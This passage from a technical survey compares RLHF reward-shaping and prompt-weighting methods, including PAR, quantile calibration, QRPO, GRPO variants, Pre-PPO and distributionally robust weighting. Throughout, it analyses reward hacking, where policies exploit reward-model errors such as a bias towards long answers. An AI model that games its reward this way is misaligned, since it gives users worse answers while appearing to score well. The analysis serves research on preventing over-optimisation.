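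Wang and colleagues had found the log-sigmoid method better than raw rewards at every level of KL divergence. The two experiments used different models, data and judges, but the difference in KL penalty may matter most. Fu and colleagues set the penalty coefficient β to 0.005, a quarter of the smallest value Wang and colleagues tried with transformed helpfulness rewards, although the two reward models may have used different scales. Fu and colleagues also used the same β for each method instead of comparing policies at equal KL divergence.

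On the two earlier prompts, with spreads of 0.2 and 2, the log-sigmoid is roughly two to six times as steep as PAR at the average base response. The same β therefore restrains the policy more under PAR at the start of training.

The result for min-max scaling supports the same conclusion. This method subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the range of scores, using the same two numbers for all prompts. If that range stays at 10, the ideal optimum is the same as with unscaled rewards and a β 10 times as large. Scaling every prompt equally can't correct an imbalance between prompts, yet min-max scaling performed almost as well as PAR. Fu and colleagues also found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate with unshaped rewards. Much of PAR's advantage may therefore come from optimising less hard overall.

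The shape of the reward probably mattered too. When the researchers doubled the training length, PAR's win rate stayed high while min-max's fell. They also found that the reward model's predicted win rates matched the judge's up to about 80% and became unreliable above that. A predicted win rate of 80% corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points, where PAR's slope is still 0.16, or nearly two thirds of its maximum. So PAR weakens the incentive to enter the unreliable range but doesn't remove it.

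Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the critic. Very large rewards are hard for the critic to predict, and bad predictions lead to erratic updates. A reward between 0 and 1 avoids extreme targets, but the log-sigmoid has no lower limit, so a response 8 points below the reference still earns about −8. The paper's theorem on the variance of returns adds little support for this explanation, because it allows a variance of up to a million at the discount factor of 0.999 used in training.

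Other experiments in the paper fit this explanation. With PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness data, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero under unshaped rewards, while PAR remained stable. PAR made less difference with GRPO, which has no critic. With Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% under unshaped rewards and finished near 62% under PAR. With Qwen3-4B, it finished slightly higher under unshaped rewards (84%) than under PAR (81%). GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which undoes any uniform shrinking of a prompt's scores, so only PAR's curvature can have an effect.

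Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR hardly improved the win rate at the best checkpoint. Its main benefit was that the policy stayed good for longer, which made the choice of stopping point less critical. This could help prompts that improve late, since training could continue without degrading the others. Fu and colleagues don't test this, as they report only averages over prompts.

### Giving every prompt the same spread

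Balashankar and colleagues replace each score with its rank among base-policy responses to the same prompt. This calibrated reward is the quantile u from the best-of-n examples, with ties counted as half. Without ties, the rewards of base responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt.

The next table compares the methods on the narrow and wide prompts, using the base policy's responses and assuming normally distributed scores. The log-sigmoid row uses the 85th percentile as its reference. The PAR row assumes many base responses.

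| Reward | Spread, narrow prompt | Spread, wide prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw or contrastive | 0.2 | 2 | 10 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.11 | 1.6 | 14 |
| PAR | 0.05 | 0.24 | 5 |
| Quantile calibration | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1 |

PAR falls between raw scores and ranks. On the wide prompt, many responses differ by several points, so the sigmoid is often close to 0 or 1 and PAR roughly counts wins. On the narrow prompt, the differences are small enough that the sigmoid is nearly linear, so PAR just multiplies them by about 1/4.

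Because only the order of the scores matters, the compressed version of ArmoRM that slowed training in an earlier experiment would give the same calibrated rewards as ArmoRM.

With u as the reward, the ideal optimum is the same for every prompt when measured in ranks. Averaging exp(u/β) over the evenly spread ranks gives

Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

average rank = 1/(1 − exp(−1/β)) − β

KL = average rank/β − log Z

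At β = 0.25, Z is 13.4. The average response moves from the 50th to about the 77th percentile of the base responses, at a KL divergence of 0.48. If the scores are normally distributed, the average score rises by 0.94 spreads, which is 0.19 points on the narrow prompt and 1.9 on the wide one. The wide prompt still gains 10 times as many points as the narrow one, down from 100 times under raw rewards.

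Equal spreads also remove one cause of over-optimisation. Two of the earlier prompts had the same errors at every rank but different score ranges. Under raw rewards, true reward peaked at β = 0.025 on one and β = 0.5 on the other. Under calibrated rewards, it peaks at β = 0.125 on both. Prompts whose errors lie at different ranges would still peak at different values of β, because calibration keeps every ranking error.

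### What ranks discard

The three prompts with two possible responses show that calibration helps prompts that stalled because their raw scores were close. If ties count as half, the better response always has a calibrated lead of 0.5, however far apart the raw scores are.

| Prompt | Gradient, raw scores | Gradient, ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses common, clear gap | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Better response rare | 0.020 | 0.005 |
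| Scores nearly equal | 0.0125 | 0.125 |

The prompt with nearly equal scores now has as large a gradient as the first prompt. The prompt with a rare better response is still as far behind the first, because calibration doesn't change how often the policy samples that response.

The drawback is that a lead of 0.05 points now has as much influence as a lead of 2 points, even if the small lead is only noise. Suppose the narrow prompt's spread of 0.2 is entirely noise. Under raw rewards with β = 1, the optimum moves only 0.02 from the base policy. Under calibrated rewards with β = 0.25, it moves 0.48, or 24 times as far, with no gain in quality. Systematic errors are worse. If the reward model scores longer answers only slightly higher, calibration could still make the answer to a simple factual question much longer.

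Ranks also don't show how much better an exceptional response is than the rest. Under calibrated rewards with β = 0.25 and no ties, no response can become more than about 4.1 times as likely as under the base policy. The earlier one-in-1,000 response with a 4-point lead, which reached a probability of about 5% under raw rewards with β = 1, would reach only 0.4%. The reward also stops growing once a response beats everything the base policy writes. This limits the incentive to pursue extreme scores but removes the incentive to improve beyond the base policy's best answers.

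In practice, the rank is an estimate. Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 base responses to each training prompt. Their error formula implies that, with 95% confidence, no rank on a given prompt is off by more than 14 percentage points. Using more base responses reduces this error but doesn't show whether the reward model's ranking is justified.

### Experiments with calibrated rewards

Balashankar and colleagues used PPO to train PaLM-2 S, a larger model than the one Wang and colleagues used. They compared win rates over the base policy across a range of KL divergences, with a larger reward model as the judge. Calibrated rewards did better than raw rewards and several other methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and matched the best methods on summarisation. Because the methods were compared at equal divergence, it is unlikely that calibration did better simply by training less. A version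 of GRPO that drew the same number of responses per prompt had similar win rates.

The researchers also reshaped the calibrated reward for policies that will later generate several responses and keep the best. The same formula can be used for every prompt because all prompts start with the same distribution of ranks. Using exp(10u), which emphasises the highest ranks, raised best-of-4 win rates over the best competing method by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarisation. For safety, they judged the policy by the worst of four responses and used −exp(−10u), which emphasises the lowest ranks. This formula improved harmlessness results by up to 5%. It encourages the policy to remove its worst answers on each prompt, although prompts with a small raw spread may have no really bad answers.

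They also claim that calibration reduces reward hacking, but they did not train a policy in the supporting experiment. They added a fixed phrase, such as "Sure", to the preferred responses in the reward model's training data and to the rejected responses in the test data. Calibrated reward models were more accurate on this test than uncalibrated ones. Exact calibration never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt, so the difference must come from ties, estimation or how they trained the calibrated models. The result is therefore weak evidence about over-optimisation during RLHF.

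Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use the same ranks in a method called QRPO, which needs no policy gradient. Because Z is known exactly, the optimal change in a response's probability follows from its rank:

π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) = exp(u/β) / Z

At β = 0.1, a response that beats all base responses should become 10 times as likely, one at the 77th percentile should stay about as likely as before, and one at the median should fall to 7% of its original probability. QRPO trains the policy to match these targets on a fixed set of responses. Training on raw rewards instead would require estimating the normalising constant Z separately for each prompt. For normally distributed scores with a spread of 1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate at β = 0.1 would take around 10⁴⁰ samples.

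QRPO can learn from a good response that the policy almost never generates, if the dataset contains one. This could help prompts that stall because good responses are rare, though the limit on how much more likely a response can become still applies.

In tests with models of about 8 billion parameters, QRPO scored higher than DPO and two related methods on both the reward model and AlpacaEval 2. The researchers trained each method in more than 200 settings, so poor tuning of the other methods is unlikely to explain the difference. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of automatic tests passed, QRPO reached 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO and 20.9% before training.

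QRPO also showed less bias towards long answers than DPO. Ranks can't be the main reason, because REBEL showed less bias too, and it learns from differences between raw scores. Matrenok and colleagues point to using reward scores directly, without first converting them into preferences. Their main results, like those of Balashankar and colleagues, are averages, so they don't show on how many narrow prompts the policy improved or on how many it merely learned the reward model's noise.

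## Changing how much each prompt counts in training

Quantile calibration gives every prompt the same reward spread by ranking responses against those of the base policy. During training, GRPO similarly divides each prompt's rewards by their spread across the policy's current responses. Keeping or dropping this division changes how much each prompt counts. Developers also decide which prompts to train on, and a few methods give extra weight to the prompts where the policy does worst.

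### How GRPO weights a prompt

GRPO handles each prompt in four steps:

1. The policy generates a group of G responses, often 8 or 16.
2. The reward model or checker scores them. The rewards r₁ to r_G have mean μ and standard deviation σ.
3. Each response i gets the advantage A_i = (r_i − μ)/σ.
4. The update makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, usually with PPO's clipping and a KL penalty.

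Four responses that score 2, 3, 3 and 4 have a standard deviation of 0.71, so their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scores of 2.975, 3, 3 and 3.025 would produce the same advantages. With two responses per prompt, the advantages are always 1 and −1 unless the scores tie. Dividing by the standard deviation then keeps only the sign of the difference between the two scores, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes.

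Two variants from 2025 change this procedure. Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", leaves out the division, so A_i = r_i − μ. This is RLOO's advantage up to a constant factor. DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) keeps the division but discards any group whose rewards are all equal, and samples other groups to fill the batch. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) describes a later method, GRESO, which uses a prompt's past rewards to skip such groups before generating any responses.

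### Right-or-wrong rewards

The effect on each prompt is easiest to calculate when a program marks every answer 1 or 0. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, showed that if k of G answers are correct, one GRPO update on that prompt equals

σ · (average gradient of the correct answers − average gradient of the incorrect ones), where σ = √(k(G − k))/G

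The gradients here are those of the answers' log-probabilities. Without the division, the factor in front is σ² instead of σ.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Factor with division | Factor without division |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In large groups, a prompt with success rate p has a factor of about √(p(1 − p)) in GRPO, which includes the division, and about p(1 − p) in Dr. GRPO, which omits it. When p falls from 50% to 5%, the factor shrinks 2.3-fold in GRPO and 5.3-fold in Dr. GRPO, so GRPO gives hard prompts a larger share of each update.

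Small groups lose much of this advantage. At a 5% success rate, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no correct answer and so contribute nothing. With the division and groups of eight, the average factor is 3.9 times smaller at a 5% success rate than at 50%. Bay and Yearick calculated that a group needs 11 answers at a 50% success rate, and 69 at 5%, to provide 95% of the large-group signal. Sampling more answers to hard prompts is therefore another way to strengthen their signal, although it takes more computing time.

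### Which objective each version climbs

Dr. GRPO climbs the average success rate, p. With the division, GRPO climbs the average of

2 arcsin √p

in the large-group limit, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to earlier work. The derivative of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Multiplying it by p(1 − p), the slope of the success rate in the two-response example, gives √(p(1 − p)), which is the factor above.

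Under the arcsine objective, raising a success rate from 1% to 2% is worth about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%, and so is raising it from 98% to 99%. The division therefore favours both the hardest and the easiest prompts, which the Dr. GRPO paper calls a difficulty bias.

This objective doesn't protect against uneven improvement. If one prompt's success rate rises from 90% to 99% and another's falls from 50% to 30%, the arcsine objective increases slightly, although the average drops by 5.5 percentage points. When prompts need conflicting changes to the same parameters, GRPO can favour this trade-off, while Dr. GRPO would not.

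To estimate how much the division matters, Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They assumed a simplified policy with a separate logit for each problem. In the large-group limit, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would supply 24.7% of the gradient with the division and 13.9% without it. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would on average produce no gradient. About 11% would produce none at any group size, because the model had solved them in all or none of its 64 recorded attempts.

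They also simulated training on 6,000 such problems, again with a separate logit for each. The quarter of problems that were hardest at the start reached an average success rate of 99% under GRPO and 88% under Dr. GRPO. DAPO was fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. Because the problems shared no parameters, the simulation leaves out interference between them. GRPO's factor is at least twice Dr. GRPO's on every problem, so if both runs used the same learning rate, part of GRPO's lead may come from larger steps.

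### A small test on a real language model

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, compared several versions of GRPO on an open 1-billion-parameter model. The task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems with automatically checked answers. Each version ran for 80 steps with two random seeds.

Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy on its two seeds, compared with 52.6% for the standard version. These leads of 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points are no larger than the biggest gap between two seeds of the same variant, which was also 1.8 points. The averages of the four variants ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%. Dr. GRPO also changed how response length entered the loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the division by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards. Two seeds and 80 steps on a small model can't rule out a modest effect, and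 overall accuracy could hide opposite changes on easy and hard problems.

The wording of the prompt mattered far more than the choice of variant. When Hou described the required answer format but gave no examples, the untrained model got 0.08% of problems right, so about 99.4% of groups of eight contained no correct answer. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, so about 80% of groups provided a signal. Like SFT, the examples made good responses common enough to learn from, which could not be achieved by changing the weight of groups with no correct answers.

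### Learned rewards: equal weight for small gaps

Prompts can differ in the size of the gaps between learned reward scores as well as in how often good responses occur. In the two-response example, the better response scores Δ points higher, and both the gradient and the reward spread are proportional to Δ, so dividing the gradient by the spread cancels Δ. The table shows the result for the three invented prompts in the large-group limit.

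| Prompt | Gradient without division | Gradient with division |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses common, gap of 2 points | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Better response rare, gap of 2 points | 0.020 | 0.10 |
| Both responses common, gap of 0.05 points | 0.0125 | 0.5 |

After the division, a gap of 0.05 (a predicted preference of 51%) pushes the policy as hard as a gap of 2 (88%). This helps an underfitted prompt if the small gap is real, but if the gap comes from an error in the reward model, the division gives that error 40 times as much influence.

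The prompt with the rare better response also benefits, but mostly in large groups, where its gradient rises from 4% to 20% of the first prompt's. In groups of eight, it rises only to about 5.6%, because most groups still lack the better response.

A checker would give every response in such a group the same score, so the group would have no effect. A learned reward model might give them scores that differ by a hundredth of a point, and the division would turn those differences into full-sized advantages. DAPO's filter wouldn't discard the group, since its scores aren't exactly equal.

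At the ideal optimum, dividing a prompt's rewards by their spread s has the same effect as replacing β with βs. With normally distributed scores and β = 1, the prompt with a spread of 0.2 gains 0.2 points instead of 0.04, and the prompt with a spread of 2 gains 2 points instead of 4. Both prompts then have a KL divergence of 0.5.

Quantile calibration also equalises the divergence, but its signal disappears once the policy's responses all score higher than the base responses. GRPO recalculates the spread of rewards from the current responses and divides by it. If a policy settles on one kind of answer and the spread falls to 0.02, this multiplies the remaining differences by 50. That can help the policy move away from a mediocre template, but it can also keep pushing answers towards any trait the reward model slightly overrates.

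### When the division amplifies noise

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes the problem by splitting each score into true quality and noise. If quality has variance v on a prompt and the noise has variance τ², normalisation divides by approximately √(v + τ²). When τ² is 0.04, noise makes up about 1% of the variance in the advantages on a prompt where v is 4, and all of it on a prompt where v is zero. The advantages have the same overall size on both prompts.

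The division doesn't make the ranking of responses on a noisy prompt any less reliable. It gives that unreliable ranking a larger say in the batch. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, derives a minimum for the mean squared error of a prompt's gradient estimate:

(1/G) · (noise variance / reward variance) · (average squared size of a response's gradient)

For a fixed amount of noise, cutting a prompt's reward spread to a tenth makes this minimum 100 times larger. Larger groups reduce it, but only if the errors are independent.

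Independent errors can do little harm. In another experiment, Hou reversed the checker's verdict on 10% of answers at random, and two training runs still achieved 91% and 106% of the gain from accurate verdicts. Random reversals shrink the expected reward gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to 0.8, but GRPO largely undoes this when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A learned reward model that favours long answers repeats the same error, so larger groups and longer training won't average it out.

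*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* provides the most direct evidence on learned rewards, from an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Dropping the division from GRPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.7% to 52.6%. The score on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, though the reported error ranges overlap slightly. Dropping the division also improved the AlpacaEval results of two related methods that rewarded varied responses, but one of them scored slightly lower on creative writing. The division made little difference on mathematics problems with checked answers.

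These results suggest that the harm from amplified noise outweighed the benefit to underfitted prompts in that setting. They don't prove this, because dropping the division also changes the size of the reward signal relative to any KL penalty. The averages could also hide prompts with small but real score gaps that improved less without the division.

Experiments in image generation support this concern. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) uses the term "illusory advantage" for cases where a reward model gives nearly identical scores to similar images and the division inflates the differences. In *GARDO* (2025), dropping the division reduced reward hacking and improved scores under rewards not used in training, while the proxy reward stayed high.

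*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) recommends filtering out prompts with low reward variance, among other remedies. For RLHF, such a filter would need a threshold above zero, unlike DAPO's. It would remove noisy prompts, but also underfitted prompts with small, real differences in reward.

The division can even change which response is best on a single prompt. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that GRPO made models overconfident when they predicted uncertain outcomes, and that removing the division mostly corrected this. Suppose the chance of rain is 70%, a group of forecasts varies slightly around 70%, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Raising the forecast by a small amount x adds x/0.7 to the reward if it rains and subtracts x/0.3 if it doesn't. These effects cancel on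 average because 0.7 × (1/0.7) − 0.3 × (1/0.3) = 0. The rewards vary more when it stays dry, so the division shrinks those updates more and makes the two effects equal in size. The average effect is then proportional to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which pushes the forecast towards certainty.

### Weighting responses by the reward model's uncertainty

Treating real and spurious differences differently during training requires an estimate of how reliable each score is. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. The median is used as the reward, and the width of the range, calibrated on held-out ratings, measures uncertainty.

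Their method converts this width into a noise variance, n_i², for response i. It then subtracts the group's average noise variance from the observed reward variance, which leaves an estimate of the real variance, v. (The method keeps v slightly above zero.) The new advantage is

A_i = [v / (v + n_i²)] · (r_i − μ)/√v

The factor in square brackets is close to 1 for a confident score and close to 0 for a very uncertain one.

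If all responses to a prompt are equally uncertain, the formula gives the ordinary GRPO advantage multiplied by √v/σ. This multiplier differs between prompts, although Pan and colleagues describe the case as a return to standard GRPO. With a noise level of 0.15 points, it is almost 1 on the prompt with a spread of 2 and 0.66 on the prompt with a spread of 0.2. If the narrow prompt's spread were only 0.15, the method would treat all of it as noise and the prompt would drop out of training. If the uncertainty estimates are right, the method can therefore distinguish real spread from noise, which ordinary division can't do.

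The researchers illustrate the method with a request for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gives a good, concise answer 8 points and a long, repetitive one 20. The group's mean reward is 9, so GRPO gives the concise answer an advantage of −0.15 and the long one 1.66. The new formula brings the long answer's advantage close to zero because its uncertainty estimate is high.

However, the formula still subtracts the ordinary mean, which the 20-point score has pulled up to 9, so the good answer still has a negative advantage. If the noise level were 12 points for the long answer and negligible for the others, the long answer's advantage would be about 0.2 and the good answer's about −0.35. The method would no longer strongly reinforce the long, bad answer, but it would discourage the good one more than GRPO does. Weighting the mean by reliability as well might avoid this.

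The published experiments test only the reward model. Pan and colleagues measured how well each method predicted the ratings in three preference datasets, using only the half of the test responses that the method was most confident about. Their method explained 54.3% of the variation in ratings on HelpSteer (52.7% for the best alternative), 79.4% on UltraFeedback (77.0%) and 98.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset (95.5%). Because the responses were selected by each method's own confidence, some of the difference may come from selecting easier responses.

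The abstract also claims less reward hacking and better alignment, but the paper reports no policy training and leaves broader tests of online RLHF to future work. The calibration data come from the same distribution as the reward model's training data, while over-optimisation tends to involve responses unlike those data, on which the reward model may be confidently wrong.

### Choosing prompts with low scores

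Developers can also change a prompt's weight by leaving it out. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance added 5 million new prompts to an existing RLHF set of 1 million, but overall performance did not improve. It peaked at around step 3,500 and then declined.

Their main reward model compared each response with a reference answer and scored the response from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning the two were equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference was a known solution. For other tasks, a Bradley–Terry reward model chose the best of several responses from the SFT model as the reference. Programs checked code and some other reasoning tasks directly.

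About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which should mean that the policy's response was better than the reference. When the researchers read the responses, they found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the reference and exploited the reward model. Reward hacking was more frequent and more severe at higher scores.

They therefore developed Pre-PPO, a method that selects the prompts with the lowest scores:

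1. Score the new prompts with the generative reward model, using the smaller of two policies.
2. Normalise the scores within each domain, such as mathematics or creative writing, because typical scores differ between domains.
3. Keep the lowest 10% and add them to the original prompts.
4. Train a new policy on the combined set.

Pre-PPO alone raised the overall test score from 34.0 to 35.1 on a policy of roughly 150 billion parameters. Logical reasoning improved from 29.5 to 31.3, but instruction-following fell from 36.3 to 35.9. On the smaller policy, of about 25 billion parameters, Pre-PPO matched ordinary training for the first 2,000 steps, then kept improving up to step 4,000 while ordinary training levelled off.

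Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% made results worse. This suggests that adding more high-scoring prompts did harm, but keeping more prompts also increased the amount of new data. The baseline used only the original prompts, and the study reports no run with a random 10% of the new ones. Such a run would show how much of the gain came from choosing low-scoring prompts.

### Does Pre-PPO help hard prompts or remove exploitable ones?

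Shen, Liu and colleagues describe low-scoring prompts as both harder to learn and less prone to reward hacking. Their resistance to reward hacking may matter more than their difficulty. Performance improved slightly when the researchers put the excluded mathematics and logic prompts back. They concluded that the harm came from creative-writing and role-play prompts whose responses differed in obvious ways. For these prompts, the reward model had no known solution to compare responses with, and its scores barely reflected small differences between them.

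The test scores over time fit this explanation. On tasks with program-checked answers, performance improved throughout training. On tasks where the reward model had a known solution as a reference, performance improved until about step 2,800. On tasks where the reference was only the best SFT response, performance peaked at around step 2,100 and then declined. So some kinds of prompt were over-optimised while others could still improve, though the study reports this by type of task and not for individual prompts.

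The researchers also changed the order of training, starting with code, then adding mathematics and finally the other prompts. This gives the checkable tasks more training before reward hacking begins on the other prompts. Combined with Pre-PPO, this order raised the large policy's score to 35.4. In a human evaluation, the combination scored 67.6, compared with 64.4 for ordinary training.

### What a low score can mean

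A prompt may score low under an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model because of the arbitrary per-prompt offset C(x), rather than because it is underfitted. Normalising scores within a domain removes the domain's average offset but leaves the differences in offset between its prompts.

Comparing each response with a reference answer, as the ByteDance reward model did, avoids this problem but introduces another, because a prompt that scores low won't necessarily benefit from more training. Its reference may be unusually good. In mathematics, the recorded solution may be wrong, in which case the policy loses every comparison by answering correctly. A request may also be impossible, such as one for a summary of a document that isn't attached.

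Low scores are also partly bad luck, so regression to the mean alone will make some of the selected prompts appear to improve.

Even a hard prompt may teach the policy little if all its responses are equally bad. It might be more useful to select prompts that have a low average score but a few responses that score much higher. A separate evaluator would have to confirm that those responses are really better, since responses that exploit the reward model would also score higher.

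Other developers select prompts by whether the reward model can judge them. *Rufus-Air* left instruction-following and agentic prompts out of the RLHF stage because the reward model couldn't reliably tell whether a response met complex constraints. *RewardBench 2* (2025) supports matching the prompts to the reward model. In its PPO experiments with 17 reward models, performance dropped significantly when the policy's training prompts differed from those used to train the reward model. Selecting prompts this way reduces over-optimisation, but performance on an excluded prompt can improve only through transfer from other prompts or in another stage of training.

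### Weighting the worst prompts

Another approach keeps all the prompts and gives more weight to those on which the policy does worst. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) develops a version for learned reward models. This version trains the policy to maximise its average reward minus the KL penalty under the least favourable mix of prompts within a chosen distance ρ of the training mix.

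The algorithm samples a response to each prompt in a batch and computes its penalised reward. It then shifts a share ρ of the total weight from the prompts with the highest rewards to the prompt with the lowest. In a batch of ten prompts with ρ = 0.2, the prompt with the lowest reward gets a weight of 30%, the two with the highest get none, and the other seven keep their 10%.

The offset C(x) makes no difference to the ordinary objective, but here it affects which prompts get extra weight. With only one response per prompt, an unlucky sample can also put a prompt at the bottom of the ranking.

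Basing the weights on each prompt's gain over the base policy's average score would remove the offset. But prompts that the base policy already answers perfectly and prompts that no policy could answer would keep getting extra weight, because their gains are among the smallest. Extra weight also does little when the gradient is tiny. Tripling the weight of the prompt with a rare better response raises its gradient only from 4% to 12% of the gradient of the prompt with two common responses and the same gap.

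Mandal and colleagues trained models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on one preference dataset and tested them on others. They applied the same kind of weighting to reward model training, which made the reward models more accurate on average and markedly better on reasoning. They also report that the robust versions of policy training did better on unfamiliar data. These tests measure how well the policies perform on new kinds of prompt, so they don't show whether performance on the worst training prompts caught up with the rest.

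Mandal and colleagues guard against the worst-case mix of prompts. The regret method of Wang, Liu and Blanchet instead guards against worst-case errors in the reward model, by adjusting the rewards of responses within each prompt. Putting more weight on low-scoring prompts does not protect against reward model errors on those prompts, and it may speed up over-optimisation there.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies the idea to groups of preference data, using DPO and no separate reward model. It minimises the loss of the worst group. Because this can hurt average performance, the paper also offers a compromise:

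(1 − χ) · average loss + χ · loss of the worst group

Setting χ to 0 gives ordinary training on the average, and setting it to 1 counts only the worst group. Working with groups reduces the influence of individual unlucky samples. The DPO loss also depends only on differences between two responses to the same prompt, so the offset C(x) cancels. However, the labels can still cause a high loss. If annotators in one group disagree so much that their choices are nearly random, the group's average loss can't stay much below 0.69 on new comparisons, and the group can keep its extra weight no matter what the policy learns.
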